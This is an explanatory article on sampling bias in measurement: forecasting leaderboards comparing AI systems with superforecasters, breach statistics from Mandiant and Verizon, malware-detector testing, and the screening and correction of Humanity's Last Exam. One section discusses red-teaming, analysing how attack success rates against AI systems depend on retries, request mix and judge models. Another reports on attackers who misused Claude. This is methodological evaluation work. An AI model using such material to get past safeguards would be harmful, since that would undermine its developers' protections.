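The first term depends only on the question, so even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it. The second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose a perfect forecaster answers three uncertain questions, and a weaker forecaster, whose forecasts are always 15 percentage points too close to 50%, answers three easy ones.

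| Forecaster | True chances | Forecasts | Expected average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50%, 60%, 30% | 50%, 60%, 30% | 0.233 |
| Weaker | 95%, 5%, 90% | 80%, 20%, 75% | 0.084 |

The weaker forecaster gets a much better score. In real data, too, the questions can affect scores much more than the forecaster does. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in individual Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model, although the 0.5% is uncertain because there were only seven models.

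An older remedy is to compare each forecaster with the others who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's average score from each forecaster's score and divides by the standard deviation, so that people gain nothing by choosing easy questions. This works as long as the other forecasters stay equally skilled. If later forecasters are better, an average result takes more skill but still counts as average.

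### Separating the forecaster from the question

ForecastBench used raw Brier scores while all its forecasters answered the same questions. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. For dataset questions it relies on a *two-way fixed effects* model, which treats each score as a sum:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + error

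Here αᵢ is the forecaster's term and γⱼ is the question's difficulty, and fitting the model means finding the values that minimize the squared errors. The model resembles item response theory but uses a sum of terms instead of a curve. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjusted score as the raw score minus γⱼ, plus the average difficulty.

A table with four questions is small enough to solve by hand. The old model is the only forecaster that answered questions from both periods.

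| Forecaster | Early 1 | Early 2 | Late 1 | Late 2 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster | 0.10 | 0.20 | | | 0.15 |
| Old model | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| New model | | | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

On the early questions, the superforecaster beats the old model by 0.08 and 0.04, an average of 0.06. On the late questions, the new model beats the old one by 0.03 and 0.05, an average of 0.04. The superforecaster is therefore 0.02 better than the new model, even though the new model's raw average is less than half the superforecaster's.

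The full calculation gives the same answer. Only differences between forecasters matter, so we can set the old model's term to 0, which makes the superforecaster's −0.06 and the new model's −0.04. We then subtract these terms from the scores and average the results for each question, which gives difficulties of 0.17 and 0.25 for the early questions and 0.095 and 0.125 for the late ones. The difficulties average 0.21 for the early questions, 0.11 for the late ones and 0.16 overall. The superforecaster's adjusted score is 0.15 − 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.10, the new model's is 0.07 − 0.11 + 0.16 = 0.12, and the old model's stays at 0.16.

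### What the link assumes

The superforecaster and the new model are compared only through the old model, so luck on a few questions can change the result. Suppose the gap between two forecasters varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each pair shares 100 questions. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.015, and a comparison through one intermediate model has a standard error of 0.021. That is about as large as the superforecasters' lead in October 2025, when their adjusted score was 0.081 and the best AI system, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. ForecastBench has many models in each round, which makes its comparisons more reliable than this example, but extra models cannot remove the effect of the superforecasters' luck on their questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters shared no questions, and that comparing them meant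 extrapolating through other models.

The model also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question. This cannot be exactly true, because no Brier score is below zero. If the late questions had been so easy that the old model scored 0.05 on them, the superforecaster's predicted score would have been −0.01. Differences in skill produce smaller differences in score on easy questions, so a system that mostly answers those will look closer to other forecasters than it would on harder ones.

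Using one term for each forecaster's skill has the same weakness as using one number for a system's ability. If late questions depend more on looking up data, and the new model is especially good at that, its adjusted score will overstate how well it would do on the superforecasters' questions.

### When the common forecaster's knowledge ages

A stored model's forecasts can become less accurate as the world changes, even though the model stays the same. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested language models on questions generated from each day's news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Part of that fall probably occurred because the earlier events were more likely to be in the training data, so the models could recall them instead of predicting them. Still, a model with no information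 about the past year is likely to forecast the next one less accurately.

Suppose the old model in the table would have averaged 0.08 on the late questions, instead of 0.11, if its knowledge had been up to date. The new model's true lead over it is then 0.01, not 0.04, and the superforecaster's true lead over the new model is 0.05, not 0.02. The old model's outdated knowledge makes the late questions look harder than they are, so new systems are overrated.

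According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent recalculation of the results, ForecastBench guards against this by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. This removes the most outdated models but not the whole bias. If every model's score worsened by 0.01 during its first year, each new model would still be compared with models whose scores had already worsened a little. Questions would seem to get 0.01 harder each year, and AI systems would seem to improve by 0.01 a year more than they did. That would be half the yearly improvement of 0.020 that Bastani and colleagues estimated for dataset questions.

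The real effect may be much smaller. ForecastBench includes the current value of the data series in each dataset question, so even an outdated model has the most important recent fact. Many newer entries can also search the web. A second round of human forecasts would test this directly, because people keep up with the news.

### Market prices as a measure of difficulty

On the tournament leaderboard, which allows search and other tools, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The difficulty of two market questions can therefore be compared even if no forecaster answered both. If the price is 70% and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market.

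Market prices incorporate the latest news, so they don't go out of date as a stored model does. But the adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's margin over the market doesn't depend on how uncertain the question is. Someone who always says 50% scores worse than the market by an average of 0.20 when accurate prices are at 95%, but matches the market on average when they are at 50%. Moving from the first set of questions to the second would therefore improve this person's adjusted score by 0.20 even though their skill hadn't changed.

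Dominus tested for this in 423,396 forecasts. When the market's error rose by 1 unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only 0.67, so the adjustment overcompensates for hard questions. But the effect was much weaker among the strongest entries. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, and correcting for their mix of questions would improve their adjusted score by only 0.0006, so the bias hardly affects the comparison people care about most.

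The published scores involve one more step. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the adjusted Brier score. Higher is better, and always saying 50% gives 50. Because B includes the average difficulty of all the questions, an old score can change as new questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their margin over the market stayed the same. The average difficulty had risen by 37%. Index scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

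### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters and AI systems were last compared directly on the same questions in 2024. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best model. The later standings all use the difficulty adjustment.

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adjusted Brier score, all questions (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
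| March 2026 | Brier Index, all questions | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

When the results are converted back to Brier scores, the best AI system went from slightly worse than the market in April to 0.022 better in August, which is more than the superforecasters' margin of 0.017. The rescaling, which affects both columns, therefore doesn't explain all of the change.

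In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with web search. Its difference from the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so a lead at least that large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. This does not show that they are equally accurate, because a noisy comparison can also miss a real difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

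On market questions, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of the superforecasters' questions that have resolved. They forecast 90, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market is 0.0016 to 0.0354, which corresponds to an index of about 72.6 to 79.6. Cassi's lead is 1 point. If just one question had resolved the other way, with the superforecasters at 80% and the market at 70%, the superforecasters' index would have been 0.7 points lower.

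These 57 market questions count as much in the overall score as the 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. Equal weighting is a reasonable target mix, since market questions more often require judgement about unusual events, but it makes the overall score much less precise than the total of 578 suggests. The 521 also overlap heavily, because the human question set had only about 110 dataset questions out of 200, and most of them were apparently counted at several dates. Outcomes at different dates are related. For example, if inflation is higher than expected after 90 days, it will often still be higher after 180.

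The two sides' market questions also had different amounts of time to resolve. Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May 2026, so by August only questions that resolved within about three months could count towards its score, while the superforecasters' questions had two years. Subtracting the market's error adjusts for differences in difficulty, but not for any tendency of AI systems to beat the market more easily on short-term questions.

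### The critics and the organisers

Good Judgment has been the most persistent critic. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. Its main complaint, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), is that the comparison is partly an extrapolation. It adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. It also objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without working in teams. These conditions limit what the result can show about human forecasting at its best, and adjusting for difficulty cannot fix that.

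Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity claim, points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions. If such questions have become more common since 2024, and AI systems are especially good at them, the newer mix favours AI. Neither side has published a count that would settle this.

Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may copy the market. Forecasters see the price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculates that submitting those prices unchanged would give an index of 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly better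 than the market if tested alone. Cassi's score therefore cannot come from copying alone, although it may still depend heavily on the price. The superforecasters saw prices too, and at least one explicitly used them.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters in a survey also pointed out that AI developers can make many attempts, while the human result comes from a single round. The top entry out of hundreds has probably been lucky as well as good. Another difference favors the humans, because their entry is the median of several people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's.

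The organisers tested their method in two ways, which Dominus summarises. In simulations where they knew each forecaster's true skill, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Some simulations included questions whose difficulty for forecasters differed from their difficulty for the market. In real data, the market rankings became fairly stable after 50 days, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, so new systems wait 50 days before joining the tournament leaderboard. The simulations are good evidence that the adjustment beats raw scores. Stability is weaker evidence, because a ranking can settle quickly and still contain a constant bias from ageing models or a changed mix of questions.

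The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, largely agrees with its critics on the main objection. It states that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and in July it announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. In November, however, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated without qualification that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench.

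### A contest with shared questions

The forecasting site Metaculus needs no adjustment because it gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

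This is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench standings, because it compares the two sides directly, without relying on an ageing model or a market price. It is less conclusive about how fast the gap narrowed. Each season has new questions, and the gap between two teams tends to be smaller on easy questions, so part of the fall from 20 points could be due to easier questions.

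## How does a changing sample of attacks distort estimates of an attacker's strength?

Researchers estimate how skilled or stealthy attackers are mainly from intrusions that someone detected, reported and shared, so the sample depends on defenders and data contributors as well as on the attackers. Nobody has a complete list of attackers and their attacks, whereas the organisers of a forecasting contest know who took part and which questions they answered.

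Suppose 60% of espionage intrusions and 10% of extortion intrusions stay hidden for at least a month. Spies want to go unnoticed, but extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid. If extortion makes up 20% of the recorded cases and espionage the rest, the share that stays hidden is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10, or 50%. If extortion rises to 60% of cases, the share falls to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10, or 30%. Attackers seem to have become much easier to catch, but the whole fall is a mix effect, because the rate for each kind of intrusion has stayed the same.

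Extortion may have become more common, in which case 30% correctly describes current intrusions. But the records would show the same fall if the dataset's owner had instead signed up an insurer that handles many extortion claims.

Records of successful intrusions omit failed attempts, so attackers can look stronger when defences improve. Suppose 1,000 crude attempts succeed 10% of the time and 100 skilled attempts succeed 50% of the time. Skilled attackers are behind 50 of the 150 intrusions, or a third. If better defences halve the success rate of only the crude attempts, skilled attackers are behind 50 of 100 intrusions, or half. The typical intruder now looks more skilled, even though the same people made the same attempts.

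### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates breaches for clients and has published statistics on them since 2010. Its best-known measure is the median *dwell time*, the number of days an intruder is present before detection. SecurityWeek reports medians of 146 days for 2015, 10 for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 14 for 2025.

Mandiant has offered two explanations for the latest rise. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false pretences. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a post announcing the report, writes that the rise "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". The first explanation is a mix effect, while the second would mean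 that intruders of a given kind have become harder to detect.

A modest change in the mix could produce the whole rise. In this table, which uses invented figures, the long-stay cases have a median of roughly 122 days.

| Found within | Long-stay cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 10% | 55% |
| 14 days | 13% | 60% |

The median time to discovery is 11 days if long-stay cases make up 11% of all intrusions, and 14 days if they make up 21%. Raising their share by ten percentage points therefore increases the median by three days, with no change in either column.

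Mandiant's other figures suggest a shift of about that size. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the threat clusters it observed, where a threat cluster is a set of activity that analysts attribute to one actor. In the longer edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), malicious insiders account for 6% of intrusions with a known starting point, up from 5%, and most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers. If espionage's share of cases rose as much as its share of clusters, espionage and insider cases together would have gained about nine percentage points.

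That condition may not hold, because one cluster can account for a single intrusion or for dozens. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of clusters in 2025, but SecurityWeek reports that about 30% of attacks had a financial motive. The mix explanation is plausible, but Mandiant's cluster shares cannot confirm it. Comparing dwell times in 2024 and 2025 within each kind of case would be a much better test.

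The mix also changed in a way that should have shortened dwell times. Mandiant found that victims detected 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43%, while outsiders alerted them to 34%, down from 43%. According to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026), the median dwell time was 9 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. An analyst who grouped cases only by who detected them would expect the overall median to fall, and would attribute its rise to stealthier attackers. Grouping cases by motive gives a different answer, so the conclusion depends on how the analyst groups them.

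Part of the long decline in median dwell time since 2015, when it was 146 days, could come from the growth of ransomware, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment. A ransom note ends the dwell time however good the victim's monitoring is. In 2025 the attackers told the victim about the breach in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. Better detection probably contributed to the decline too, but the overall medians don't show how much.

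Dwell time is also unknown until someone finds the intruder. Mandiant's cases involving one piece of espionage malware had an average dwell time of 393 days, so many similar intrusions that began in 2025 will not enter the statistics until 2026 or later. Better detection can therefore make attackers look stealthier. Suppose defenders find 100 intrusions a year, 30 of which have lasted more than a month. A new detection tool then uncovers another 50 that had gone unnoticed for more than a month. That year, the share lasting more than a month rises from 30% to 53% (80 of 150).

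Mandiant's 2026 edition also divides phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, into email and live methods such as phone calls. Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing reached 11%. Together they made up 17% of intrusions in 2025, so phishing as a whole did not become less common. If the 2024 email figure included a few cases that would now count as voice phishing, the new categories explain part of the fall in email phishing.

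### Verizon's changing contributors

Mandiant's sample consists of its own investigations, while the telecommunications company Verizon combines its own cases with public reports and data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) acknowledges that contributors "come and go" and that this affects the dataset. A broad sample depends less on one firm's clients, but its composition is harder to keep constant.

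The effect was visible a year earlier. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) put the share of espionage-motivated breaches at 17% and said the rise was partly due to changes in its contributors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports an increase of 163%, which Verizon's analysts attributed mainly to publicly known cases and possibly to geopolitical tension.

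If espionage's share rose by 163% to reach 17%, it was previously about 6.5%. If the old sources stayed at 6.5% and a new source, with espionage in 60% of its cases, supplied a fifth of the dataset, the overall share would be 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 17%. One specialised contributor could therefore produce the whole increase. Verizon does not claim that this happened, and some of the increase may well have been real.

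The figures for individual industries are even less stable. The table gives the share of breaches with an espionage motive in four industries that both editions cover.

| Industry | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 18% | 21% |
| Finance | 12% | 3% |
| Healthcare | 16% | 2% |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 15% |

Verizon (2025) called the rise of espionage in healthcare concerning and reported a "nearly sixfold surge" in manufacturing, from 3% to 20%. A year later, Verizon found espionage in only 2% of healthcare breaches. Given what Verizon had already written about its contributors, a change in the sample seems at least as likely an explanation as spies losing interest in hospitals. Verizon also excludes cases with unknown values from its percentages, so these shares depend on which breaches had an identifiable motive.

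For the 2026 edition of its breach report, Verizon added contributors and collected more bulk data on major extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups' activity. The number of breaches in the report rose from 12,195 to more than 22,000, but this doesn't mean that breaches nearly doubled worldwide. The share involving ransomware rose from 44% to 48% over the same period. If that share had stayed at 44% among the sources behind the first 12,195 cases, a 53% share among the other 10,000 or so would account for the whole rise. Verizon warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available.

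Some of the apparent changes come from definitions. The share of breaches that began with stolen or guessed login details fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon had added an overlapping category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Without the new category, the share would have been 16%, so the change in classification accounts for a third of the 9-point fall.

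The trend in ransom payments also depends on which edition the figures come from. The 2025 edition gave the median payment as $115,000, down from $150,000. The 2026 edition gives $139,875 and describes this as a continued decline, from $150,000 the year before. Taking each year's figure from its own edition gives a rise of 22%, while the comparison within the 2026 edition gives a fall of 7%. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a trend should use figures from one edition, although that does not correct for a change in who contributed.

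Verizon acknowledges most of these problems. Its methodology distinguishes random sampling error, which is at most 0.9 percentage points either way for breaches, from the bias of an unrepresentative sample. In an appendix to the 2026 report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that a ransomware share of 48% applies only to breaches that succeeded, were noticed, met Verizon's criteria and reached a contributor, so it is not an organisation's chance of suffering a ransomware attack.

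Verizon could make its trends more reliable by publishing a second series based only on contributors who supplied data in both years. It already does something similar for software repairs, where it compares total numbers because the number of organisations in the data has hardly changed. The second series would still be reliable only if each contributor's mix of cases stayed the same. An insurer that started selling to hospitals, for example, would remain in the series but could contribute a different mix of cases.

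Both publishers sell security services, so they benefit when customers think attackers are becoming more dangerous. This is a reason to prefer their tables and method notes to their press releases, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong. Both companies also publish details that weaken their own headline claims.

### Attackers who use AI

Incident data contain little about the tools attackers used in preparation, so Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study attackers who misused Claude. The data cover 793 actors between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had taken action against all of them and had enough information to analyse their behaviour. The median actor sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques found in at most one known piece of malware.

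Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. The evidence supports this well for the actors in the sample, but the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught. Skilled attackers may be better at avoiding notice or may use models that no company monitors. As Verizon points out, the analysis could find rare techniques but not entirely new ones, because it sorted behaviour into an existing catalogue.

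The two datasets also differ in how attacks begin. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining access, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising the success rate of phishing against organisations. That is possible, but a constant share is weak evidence for it. If AI made every method, including phishing, 50% more successful, there would be more breaches but phishing's share would stay the same.

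### Lessons from malware detectors

Researchers who test malware detectors choose their own samples, so they have been able to measure how much a bad choice distorts the results. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) examined tests that ignore time, using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly 10% of them malicious. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest.

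Researchers had usually tested malware detectors with cross-validation, in which they shuffle all the apps, train on most of them and test on the rest. A detector can then learn from apps released after the ones it is tested on. DREBIN, a well-known detector, had an F1 score of about 0.91 in such a test. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on the first year's apps and tested it on apps from the following two years, its average score was 0.58.

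The second figure better estimates how a detector would do if a company installed it and never updated it. The fall does not measure how much more skilled malware writers had become, because harmless apps change as well, and a detector can fail on new malware just because it differs from the old.

*TESSERACT* also required a realistic proportion of malware in the test set, because the F1 score depends on that proportion. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. The table shows its F1 score at three proportions of malware.

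| Share of malware in the test | Share of alarms that are correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.62 |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a researcher who tested it on mostly malicious apps would report a far higher score than one who used a realistic mix.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for such errors. Every paper had at least three of ten common pitfalls, and sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers.

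In one experiment, they studied samples whose source reveals the label. Researchers often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from other app markets. A detector can then score well by recognising the market. Arp and colleagues found that a reference to Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. When they took the malware from Google's store as well, the share of malware caught fell by more than 10% for one detector and 15% for another. Accuracy hardly changed, because most of the apps were harmless. If malware makes up a tenth of the sample, missing another 10% of it lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

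Breach data can have the same flaw. If most espionage cases come from one contributor and most extortion cases from another, an apparent difference between spies and extortionists may reflect how the two contributors investigate and record breaches.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collects more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing, and so allows tests over a much longer period than the three years of *TESSERACT*. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) repeats the earlier review of pitfalls, this time for security research that uses language models. All 72 papers it examined had at least one of nine pitfalls, and they discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present, so the warnings from 2019 and 2022 evidently did not carry over to the new field.

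### When two attack success rates are comparable

Evaluators also test AI systems by attacking them, or by using them as attackers. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce something its developer has forbidden, and the *attack success rate* is the percentage of attempts that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these rates often doesn't show which attack is stronger or which system is weaker, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

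Estimates of an attacker's strength depend partly on how testers define an attempt. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on a single try. A team that tries once per request reports a success rate of 2%. A team that tries 50 times per request and counts the request as a success if any try works reports 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The attack and the system are the same in both tests, so the higher figure is not evidence of a stronger attack. Each figure may still be useful, since some attackers can try repeatedly and others can't.

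The choice of requests affects an attack's measured success rate, just as the choice of tasks affects a benchmark score. A set with many borderline requests will give a higher rate than one made up mostly of requests that the system nearly always refuses. Some borderline requests may not even break the developer's rules, in which case answering them is not a failure. Reweighting the results to a common mix of requests can help, under the same conditions as for benchmark tasks.

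A language model often decides whether an attack worked, and its mistakes also distort the estimated success rate. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, and two automatic judges each recognise 90% of the real successes. The first wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes, and the second 20%. The measured success rate would be 13.5% with the first judge and 27% with the second. To compare results from different teams, evaluators therefore need the original responses, so that one judge can score all of them, and preferably also a sample that people have checked.

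### The UK's cyber doubling times

To measure AI systems' offensive ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates their time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, as METR does on software tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months.

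Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, newer one. The difference could come from faster progress, the addition of new models to the fitted line, or a change in the tasks or their recorded lengths. The two doubling times alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Even with identical tasks, one new model can change the estimated doubling time considerably. Suppose seven models, released four months apart, lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of eight months. An eighth, released four months later, has a horizon four times as long as the line predicts. Refitting the line to all eight models gives a doubling time of six months. The eighth model may be the start of a faster trend or an exception, and only later models can show which.

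If the tasks also changed, even fairly small errors in the recorded human times could explain the gap between the two growth rates. Over a year of releases, the gap would disappear if those errors had doubled the newest models' horizons relative to the oldest models'. METR's estimates of human time can easily be off by a factor of two, so an error that large on AISI's longest tasks is plausible. AISI could rule this out by running a few old and new models on only the tasks that were in the suite at both dates and recalculating the trend.

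The suite is also narrow by design, covering a single field with set tasks that evaluators can score. A 4.7-month doubling time is therefore evidence about skill at cyber tasks and does not imply that actual intrusions are growing at that rate. A real intruder can complete every technical step and still fail because defenders notice. Breach statistics reflect the effect of those defenders but leave out the attacks they stopped.

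## How should a test suite be renewed without breaking its trend?

AISI could check its trend on shared tasks only if it had kept the old tasks and could still run some old models, so evaluators have to plan for this before they change a suite. They usually change a suite because models pass nearly every task, answers have leaked into training data, or some tasks are faulty. In each case they tend to learn of the problem from the models' results, so the repair can itself introduce selection bias. Removing tasks that models pass makes a suite harder. Removing tasks on which a model did suspiciously well has the same effect, even if some of those successes were legitimate. Looking for faults only among failed tasks tends to raise scores, because nobody corrects the tasks that a model passed thanks to a mistake in the answer key.

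### Keeping only the tasks a model has failed

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a pool of 1,000. Evaluators run it once and build a new suite from the 500 or so tasks it fails, so its score on that suite starts at 0%. If they run the same model again, it passes about 250 of the 500 and scores about 50%. The score rises without any improvement in the model because the first run selected the tasks on which it had been unlucky.

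Tasks in a real pool differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always solves a third of them, solves another third half of the time, and never solves the rest, so that its true score is again 50%. If the evaluators run the model once and keep only the tasks it fails, they keep all the impossible tasks and half of the uncertain ones, and the model scores 17% on a rerun. If they run it five times and keep only the tasks it fails every time, it scores 1.5% on a rerun. Repeated screening removes most of the spurious rise, but it also makes the suite less like the pool, on which the model still scores 50%.

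Screening out tasks that an old model passes also makes later progress look larger. Suppose the old model reliably passes 800 of 1,000 tasks, and evaluators build a suite from the other 200. A new model passes the same 800 and half of the rest. It scores 90% on the full pool, compared with 80% for the old model, and 50% on the suite, compared with zero. Both comparisons are correct, but they describe different target populations.

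Evaluators who want mostly hard tasks can avoid the bias by keeping a random sample of the tasks the model passed. In the first example, they could keep all 500 failed tasks and a random 100 of the 500 passed tasks, and give each of those 100 a weight of five. On a rerun, the model passes 250 of the previously failed tasks and 50 of the previously passed ones, for a weighted total of 500 out of 1,000. This is importance weighting with known sampling probabilities. It makes the estimate somewhat less precise and uses 100 places in the suite for tasks that may look too easy.

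### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tested each question on leading models before human experts reviewed it. A question that required an exact answer passed only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all got it wrong. If it contained no image, two more OpenAI models also had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

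The first published scores were very low.

| Model | Used to screen questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. Someone who guessed at random on those and left the others blank would score up to 4.8% on average, which is higher than four of the eight models scored. Those models probably scored so low because screening favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Grok 2, which was not used for screening, scored about as low as the models that were, so the organisers had evidently found questions that most models of that generation could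 not answer, rather than just questions that one model happened to get wrong.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low "partially by design". They attribute the remaining successes to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. The early scores show that these models failed on these questions, but they are not estimates of how often the models would fail on expert questions in general. Comparisons between models also need care because question selection used o1 but not o3-mini, which may explain some of o3-mini's lead on text questions (13.4% to 7.8%).

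Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and models never match those keys but solve 85% of the sound questions. All 50 faulty questions pass the screen, along with about 142 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 26%. Human reviewers then have to find the errors, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) did not have to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes.

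The estimated error rate depends on who checks the answers and how. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a higher figure from the research organisation FutureHouse, which combined human review with AI analysis. Part of the gap comes from the rule for counting errors, since the 18% rises to 25% if one expert's disagreement is enough to count an answer as wrong.

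### Correcting the exam

Researchers at Alibaba later revised the whole set in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They certified 668 questions without changes, repaired and certified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The team accepted unchanged questions only when it saw no serious ambiguity, and it called a question uncertain if it lacked the expertise to decide, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the answers were false.

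Zhai and colleagues then ran eight models on both the original and revised sets, which is the comparison a renewal needs. Accuracy was on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole rise came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the set. A reader who compared an old model's original score with a new model's revised score would mistake the effect of these corrections for progress.

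The revision process could favour models. The team had several models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the answer key as a sign of a possible error. Models also suggested some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they looked harder at questions on which models disagreed with the key, they would have missed more of the errors in the key that models also made. Experts who had not seen any model's answers could measure this bias by auditing a random sample of questions.

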